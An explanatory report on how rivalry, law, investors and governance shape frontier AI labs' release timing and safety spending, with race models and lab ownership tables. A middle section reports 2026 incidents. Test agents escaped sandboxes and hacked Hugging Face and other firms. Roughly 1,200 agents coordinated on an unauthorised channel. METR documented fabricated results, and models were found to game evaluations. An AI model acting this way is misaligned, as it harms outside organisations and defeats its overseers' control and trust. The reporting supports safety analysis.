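# How competition, regulation and other outside limits shape AI labs' release dates and safety spending

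## What labs decide and what limits them

A few companies train the most capable AI systems. Their leaders decide when to begin training a new model, how long to test it, who may use it first, and how much money, staff and computing power to spend on making it safe. Outside pressures affect these decisions. Competitors can overtake a company that waits, governments can impose fines, large customers can leave, and shareholders can demand revenue. Researchers, executives and officials disagree about which of these pressures change what the companies do, and about whether easing them would make the companies more or less careful.

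A lab, or frontier developer, is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The main American labs are OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are behind them. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei had a reason to make the gaps sound small, since he was arguing that a six-week delay at his own company was a real sacrifice. Still, an early case fits his estimate. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety tests, and about three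 months later OpenAI launched a similar product, ChatGPT, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

A lab's lead is how long it could stop improving its models before its nearest rival caught up. If Amodei is right, the American labs' leads over one another are a few months at most. WPXI also reported an estimate by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If rivals have sped up as much, a six-week pause now gives up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week pause did in 2025.

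### The stages at which a lab can wait

A release decision is the choice of when to make a model available, to whom and with which safeguards. Labs make this decision in stages and can wait at any of six points.

The earliest decision is when to start training. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and to improve alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. Outsiders have trouble checking such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than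 a month" in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay may not have left the machines idle. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered if Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would spend the weeks on later training that it had planned anyway.

That later training is largely reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. A lab can halt it midway. Fortune (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI did so for some models in the summer of 2026.

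Labs also decide how long to test a model before releasing it. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. A week of testing may provide less assurance today. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

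Internal deployment is a lab's own use of a model that customers don't have yet and may never get. Labs use new models to write code and do research, including research towards the next model. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable, but safety and security work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. The 14-day wait is hard to verify because Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research.

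A lab can next give limited access to a model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic releasing models first to selected partners. Such a release can bring in revenue and evidence of misuse before others get access.

General release comes last, and a lab can hold back one model while it releases another. Scripps News ran the headline *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but also reported that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in recent months. Business Today specified that Anthropic put off general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve. A lab can also release a model on time with added protections. Bengio and colleagues found that several companies did this in 2025 when their tests could not rule out that a new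 model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, four labs disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself over many steps.

The most serious case was the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. OpenAI described it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was testing the hacking ability of several models that had weaker safeguards than its public products. Agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for solutions to the test. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Between 11 and 13 July they executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines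 and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced its own involvement on 21 July. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

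Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated independently. They found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a channel OpenAI had not authorised. Earlier accounts were based on the assumption that one or two agents were involved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

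OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites the company's technical report. In early July, OpenAI's security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, and the company then resumed the tests. OpenAI says the people leading that response did not know about the agents' improvised channel or understand what it meant.

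KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed from other labs. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August Meta said a Muse model had got into another company's systems during a test that an outside firm had misconfigured. On 18 September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

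Agents had misbehaved before July. A May 2026 METR report on the models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally documented 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments and fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Hugging Face breach happened before any release decision, during the testing that is supposed to make release safe, so a longer wait between testing and release would not have prevented it. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to isolate its tests better or stop them when the first alerts came.

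### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending covers the money, computing power, staff and calendar time that a lab gives to testing, securing and aligning its models. Staff and time count because a lab that moves an engineer from a new feature to security gets less feature work done.

In response to the incidents, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. Anthropic responded by moving around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could go back, according to Axios. By November it was also shifting well over 100 people from model training and related work to security, alignment and monitoring. It had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was reviewing its training data, Business Today reported.

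A lab would pay for some safety work even if it had no concern for the public, because reliable software keeps customers and secure weights keep competitors from copying an expensive product. Any total for safety spending therefore depends on how much of the security budget it includes.

### The outside limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Willingness depends on what the lab's leaders want. An outside limit is anything other than their own wishes that makes a choice impossible or harmful to the lab.

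Labs cite competition from rivals more readily than any other limit. Anthropic's published safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported. This is a competitor clause, a passage that lets a lab relax a safeguard because of what others do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic mainly justified the change by citing a collective action problem, in which the level of catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer and a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind.

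The law still places few requirements on AI labs. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to make some practices legal requirements. Officials can also use older powers. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents.

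Customers put conflicting pressures on labs. When Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the department stopped using Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. In the following days, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts.

Investors supply the money for training and expect a return on it. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and had warned buyers in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches noted. How far shareholders can overrule a lab's leaders depends on its voting structure. Suppliers and lenders also matter because the bills for chips and data centres fall due whether or not the model has shipped.

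Courts can make a lab pay for harm after it happens, and insurers can charge for that risk in advance or refuse to cover it. Amodei argues that AI companies should be held responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with an AI statute. thezvi quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The last limit is staff, because few people can do this work and they have other offers. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, though this is only his account. Employees also cause delays, as the safety team did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

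### When a limit binds

A limit binds only if it changes what a lab does, however strict it looks on paper. thezvi, a blogger who follows the labs closely, remarks that the major ones already test their models before release and would be insane not to. A law that required only testing before release would therefore change nothing at those labs, while one that blocked release after a bad result might change a lot.

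Discretion is the range of choices that outside limits leave to a lab's leaders. Suppose a lab has finished a model and its leader wants to test it for ten weeks. The law requires at least two weeks of testing, and rivalry makes anything beyond four very costly, so the leader tests for four. Rivalry is the binding limit here, and abolishing the law would not change how long the lab tests.

A leader who wants only one week of testing will test for two, because the law requires it, and competition will have no effect. A leader who wants three weeks will test for three, and neither the law nor competition will change that.

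| The leader wants | Both limits | Law only | Rivalry only | Neither limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 weeks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 week | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The most and least careful of these leaders end up two weeks apart with both limits in place and nine weeks apart with neither. Weaker limits give more weight to what the leader wants, which can mean more testing or less. Whether labs would be safer without competition therefore depends on who runs them and which other limits remain.

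The case simplifies reality in two ways. First, competition is a matter of degree. Each extra week of testing loses a lab some ground to its rivals, but a determined leader can accept that loss. Second, the limits affect each other. If the law required ten weeks of testing from every competing lab at once (a common rule), a lab that tested for ten weeks would no longer give its rivals a six-week advantage, and the four-week ceiling would rise.

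If a lab tests a model for four weeks before release, an outsider cannot tell whether its leader wanted ten weeks but cut testing short because of competition, or wanted only four. A leader in either position might blame competition. To distinguish the two cases, the outsider has to see what the lab does when a limit changes, or find a time when it could have waited without losing much and check whether it did.

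## The view that rivalry forces labs to hurry

Lab leaders who blame competition for short testing have a serious argument based on the collective action problem, which Anthropic cited when it loosened its safety policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a lab that delays a release risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If one of those competitors builds an equally dangerous model, the delay does little to protect the public. Even a leader who cares a great deal about safety may therefore decide to keep pace.

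*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Here, defecting means racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The paper rejects the conclusion, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, makes opponents more likely to race, and may gain the racers less than they expect. So whether hurrying is rational depends on how much a lab gains by being first and how much of the added danger it bears itself.

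There is little direct evidence that fear of rivals makes labs cut back on safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points to major labs that closed safety teams, but a leader who never valued such a team would have closed it even without rivals. Most of the case rests on mathematical models and a few experiments.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precautions therefore make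 a team less likely to win but reduce the risk of disaster if it does.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each win it takes from a rival this way is worth s × e to it. However, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. Gain and loss balance when

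s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A higher μ raises it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
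|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak can win only by skimping on precautions. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second-strongest. If the lead is small, the strongest team has to cut precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worth the risk to try to overtake. The American labs are close to this situation if they are only months apart, as Amodei says, and watch each other's results.

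More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The result depends on enmity between the teams, because teams that don't care who wins take every precaution, however many teams there are. A leader might want to win for an unselfish reason, such as distrust of a rival's precautions. That distrust would be mistaken when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because all the teams then end up equally careful.

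### The price of one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) works out when a lab would accept one more month of delay. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

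Delay adds some hazard because labs spend longer with risky models in use, but it also reduces hazard by giving them time to learn more about safety before they reach each new level of capability. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. If V is 1%, an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01, which is about one percentage point of catastrophe probability when the hazard is low.

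Four other quantities matter:

- N is the number of labs, three in the main case.
- r is the discount rate, the value a payoff loses when it comes a month later. Gan uses 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.
- κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning commercial leadership. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.
- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. Each lab keeps the rest of its value whoever wins. Gan sets π at 0.5.

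If a lab delays by a month while its rivals do not, it avoids only V/N, because it accounts for only one Nth of the industry's hazard.

A lab that delays its release by a month loses r because everything it earns arrives a month later. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. When the labs are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers this by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), or κ(N−1)/N². If the prize is Π and each lab keeps a value B whether or not it wins, the lab's expected payoff is Π/N + B before the delay, and the lower chance of winning reduces it by Π × κ(N−1)/N². As a fraction of the expected payoff, this loss is κ(N−1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB).

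The lab accepts the delay if the hazard it avoids exceeds both costs:

V/N > r + κ(N−1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition:

V > Nr + κ(N−1)π.

If a common rule makes all the labs wait a month, they avoid the full V and no lab's odds of winning change. Their only loss is that the payoff comes later, so they accept the delay if V > r.

With three labs, Nr is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%. The contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. A racing lab therefore waits only if another month lowers the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Labs under a common rule wait for any reduction above 0.25 points, so the racing lab's threshold is 33 times as high.

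In Gan's main scenario, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs as a group, they put in 0.06%, take 69 months and run a 6% risk. Few governments or investors would accept a near-halt of that length. If the rule can lengthen the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47%.

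### Adding labs to the race

Both parts of the hurdle grow with the number of labs, because each lab counts a smaller fraction of the hazard it causes and has more rivals it could take the prize from. If the prize stays at three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, π falls from 0.6 with two labs to 0.43 with four, but the effect of the extra rivals outweighs that fall.

| Labs | Nr | κ(N−1)π | Hurdle per month | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
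|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures depend on the assumption that an industry with four labs is no more dangerous than one with two, as long as all the labs move at the same speed. If each new lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, each lab's research share can fall as more labs join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

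Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result from different assumptions. Gan assumes each new lab has its own computing power, while they divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms and let each firm split its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives.

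They also find that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some lab leaders warn of disaster and still spend billions on development. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that applied to every lab would free them from having to race.

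Giving every firm more resources, such as chips and computing power, always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety. Rationing chips in a market with few firms could therefore make AGI less safe.

### When one lab holds back

If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would require, and the other two respond in their own interest, those two slow from 50% to 35% and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three labs made the cut, the risk would fall to 6%. One lab cutting alone therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

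By Gan's formulas, the careful lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in a hundred. Milder restraint is similarly ineffective. If one lab cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, and that drop is only 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

If one lab slows down, its rivals might not. In Gan's model, when the labs are nearly level and one slows slightly, the others also slow down only if the prize is more than N(N−2) times what each lab keeps regardless of the outcome, where N is the number of labs. With three labs, the threshold is three times. If the prize is below the threshold, the others speed up. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is exactly at the threshold. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a lab that can credibly commit to going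 slowly, because in their model its competitors can respond by slowing down, which can leave every firm better off.

More safety work does not end the race either. In Gan's model, when the share of computing power that every lab must devote to safety rises from 5% to 25%, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With a common rule on speed, the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

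Better safety research has a similar effect. If labs learned 25% more from each month of it, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if they kept the same speed. But racing labs speed up because delay now protects them less, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the audits can lower the risk, but they don't reduce what each lab gains by hurrying.

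### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, so the percentages are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would settle on that share.

This last choice limits what the model can prove. At a 50% research share, one more month of delay is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard that labs impose on each other explain 0.75% of that, and Gan attributes the remainder to the contest. The calculation therefore estimates how strong the contest would have to be for labs that believed in a 75% risk to still go at full speed. It doesn't establish that competition is the reason they do so, because a leader who doubted the danger or loved building models might choose the same speed.

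Even within the model, the share Gan credits to the contest depends on the order of calculation. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each lab first has to account for all the hazard it causes, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the damage it does has more reason to chase the prize.

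The model also leaves out customer revenue. In the four-lab case, the labs put 95% of their computing power into research and 5% into safety, which leaves none for serving customers. A real lab that did this would soon struggle to pay for its chips. The need for revenue would limit the research share, but it could also make labs hurry, since a better AI model attracts customers right away.

Customers are worth nothing to the labs in Gan's model, so a lab free to choose would move the computing power that serves customers into safety. Gan therefore fixes safety effort, which means the model explains speed but is of little use for estimating how much rivalry reduces safety budgets. Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, let competitors trade speed against safety.

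In Gan's model, each lab must also pick one research share for the whole period. Gan places three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability scale, which labs at full speed cross in the last three months. A real lab could hurry through the early part and slow down near the end. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while a safety threshold rises and they share a risk of disaster.

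Gan also ran the model with a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing lab's hurdle per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Multiple of the common rule's hurdle | 33 | 6.9 |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Research share without a contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Contest's part of the gap in risk, average of both orders | 65% | 44% |

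At 25%, racing labs still go much faster than they would under a common rule, and they run several times the risk. But on average, this is now less because of the contest than because each lab ignores the hazard it imposes on the others.

If the risk is below about 12%, labs would put more than half their computing power into research even with no prize for speed. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those estimates were not specifically for a full-speed takeoff, for which a higher figure would be reasonable. Still, leaders who privately put the risk at 5% would hurry even without a rival, so weaker competition would do little to slow them down.

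### Publishing everything at once

In Gan's model, labs would stop racing if each published every capability finding immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead, and speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also raise the danger and bring forward the arrival date for everyone in the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to slow down would therefore face the same choice as the whole industry, with a hurdle of r. Research would fall to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, compared with 0.33% if only the contest disappeared.

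This can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous. In their model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but don't acquire their rivals' methods, and a team can still win by cutting precautions. In Gan's case, no team can win that way, because all teams share every gain in speed.

Partial publication could combine the drawbacks of openness and secrecy, because labs that share most of their findings would be nearly level, and whichever kept its latest advance secret could still pull ahead. Gan accepts that real publication would come with delays, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Publication also has no built-in enforcement, so a lab that secretly held back its best results would regain the advantage that the arrangement is meant to remove.

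### People and language models in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They adapted the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety procedures move faster but may lose everything they have earned. They recruited participants online, paired them as competing companies and analysed the choices of 338 people.

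In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A player who chose Safe earned 1 point if the opponent did the same and 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

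The player whose company was in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. Anyone who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A nine-round game at the 90% level shows the temptation to choose Unsafe. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even after allowing for the setback. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7 points.

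Players chose Unsafe often at every level of risk. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. Players chose Unsafe somewhat less at 60% and 90% than in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing their first results.

The opponent's behaviour mattered more. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers had not planned this analysis. In a second regression, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect how reckless each pair was overall.

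The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the result is significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead.

The experiment also had no group without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the risk, so they could not measure how much competition increased unsafe play. The unsafe option also paid more in every round, whatever the opponent did, so people might have chosen it often even without a rival. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

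Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The researchers also ran races of three, four and five players with two of OpenAI's models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, although Gan's model might lead one to expect that it would. But the payoffs also changed in those games, so the results don't isolate the effect of an extra competitor.

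It is unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another, smaller model on the rules, it recalled them correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Changing the description of the executive a model was playing from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, although the rules and the rivalry stayed the same. Those descriptions worked as instructions, so this result is weak evidence of how much a real executive's temperament would matter.

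## The view that leaders have more choice than they claim

Whatever pressure rivalry puts on the labs, some critics think their leaders have much more discretion than they admit.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, made an early version of this argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She asked why people who feared AI seldom considered "averting doom by not building the doom machine". She argued that societies had held back other valuable technologies, such as human cloning, and that there is no benefit in building AI first if it is likely to kill whoever does so.

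Applied to the labs, the argument is that leaders hold the votes, so investors can't dismiss them for going slowly, and that the labs have enough cash and revenue to survive a delay. It also holds that company law lets directors weigh the public good against profit, and that leaders who call the race unavoidable help to cause it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the share prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 and found evidence for the claims about votes and money. He concludes that the founders "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and that the company "has spent very little money". He also notes that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, which is the kind of claim to have no choice that Grace distrusted.

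### Where managers get their discretion

Oliver Williamson set out a theory of managerial discretion in *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior* (1964). If a company could earn $10 billion a year, and its investors would replace the managers if it earned less than $4 billion, the managers can give up as much as $6 billion of profit for things they value. Williamson had larger staffs and perks in mind, but a lab's leader could use the money for extra months of testing.

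Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that managers give up more profit for things they value when they own less of the company. A sole owner loses the whole of each dollar given up, but a manager who owns a fraction α of the shares loses only α dollars, so he keeps spending until the last dollar brings him a benefit worth α dollars. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 3.2% of its ordinary shares after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A delay that costs shareholders $1 billion therefore costs each founder about $32 million. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so the personal loss is nearer $6 million. But a founder who wanted to build a reckless model would also bear only a small part of the financial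 loss.

Investors who expect Anthropic's founders to slow down pay less for its shares. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called the company's voting design "deviously self-serving" and wanted a much larger discount, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*. The discount reduces what the seller receives at the time of the sale. Once Anthropic has the money, its founders can slow down without the company taking another discount until it needs more capital.

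Oliver Hart's *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (1983) explains how competition shrinks this discretion. In his model, managers must reach a profit target but gain nothing from beating it. When costs fall across an industry, they could reach the target with less effort, but rival firms run by their owners respond by producing more, which pushes prices down and forces the managers to keep working. David Scharfstein showed in 1988 that the result can reverse if managers also value income above the target.

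Hart treats anything managers take for themselves at the expense of profit as slack, and holds that customers gain when competition removes it. At an AI lab, the slack might be ten weeks of testing or a bigger model than customers will pay for.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

The five American labs differ widely in how much control their chief executives have.

| Lab | Chief executive | Who chooses the directors | Who could outvote or remove the chief executive |
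|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A trust elects four of seven; the founders control the vote on the other three | The board; any four founders can decide a stockholder vote |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The board and the Foundation |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Stockholders of its parent, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin had just over half the votes in 2025 | The board, or Page and Brin together |
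| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Nobody, by vote |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Musk, through his control of its parent, SpaceX | Nobody, by vote |

Anthropic's first draft prospectus left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but in a later draft the founders gave themselves a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A company in which each founder has one vote owns the share, so Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him. If the founders can't reach a decision, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the other stockholders' votes. The share lapses only if a supermajority of the founders gives it up, or if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days and a further 450-day transition passes.

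The trust is the stronger check on Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained that its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can't dismiss him themselves, but they elect and remove a majority of the directors, who can dismiss him. But thezvi thinks that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, it might restrain a chief executive who mismanaged the company but do little about one who released models too early.

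OpenAI's main limits come from the terms on which the attorneys general of Delaware and California let it restructure in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

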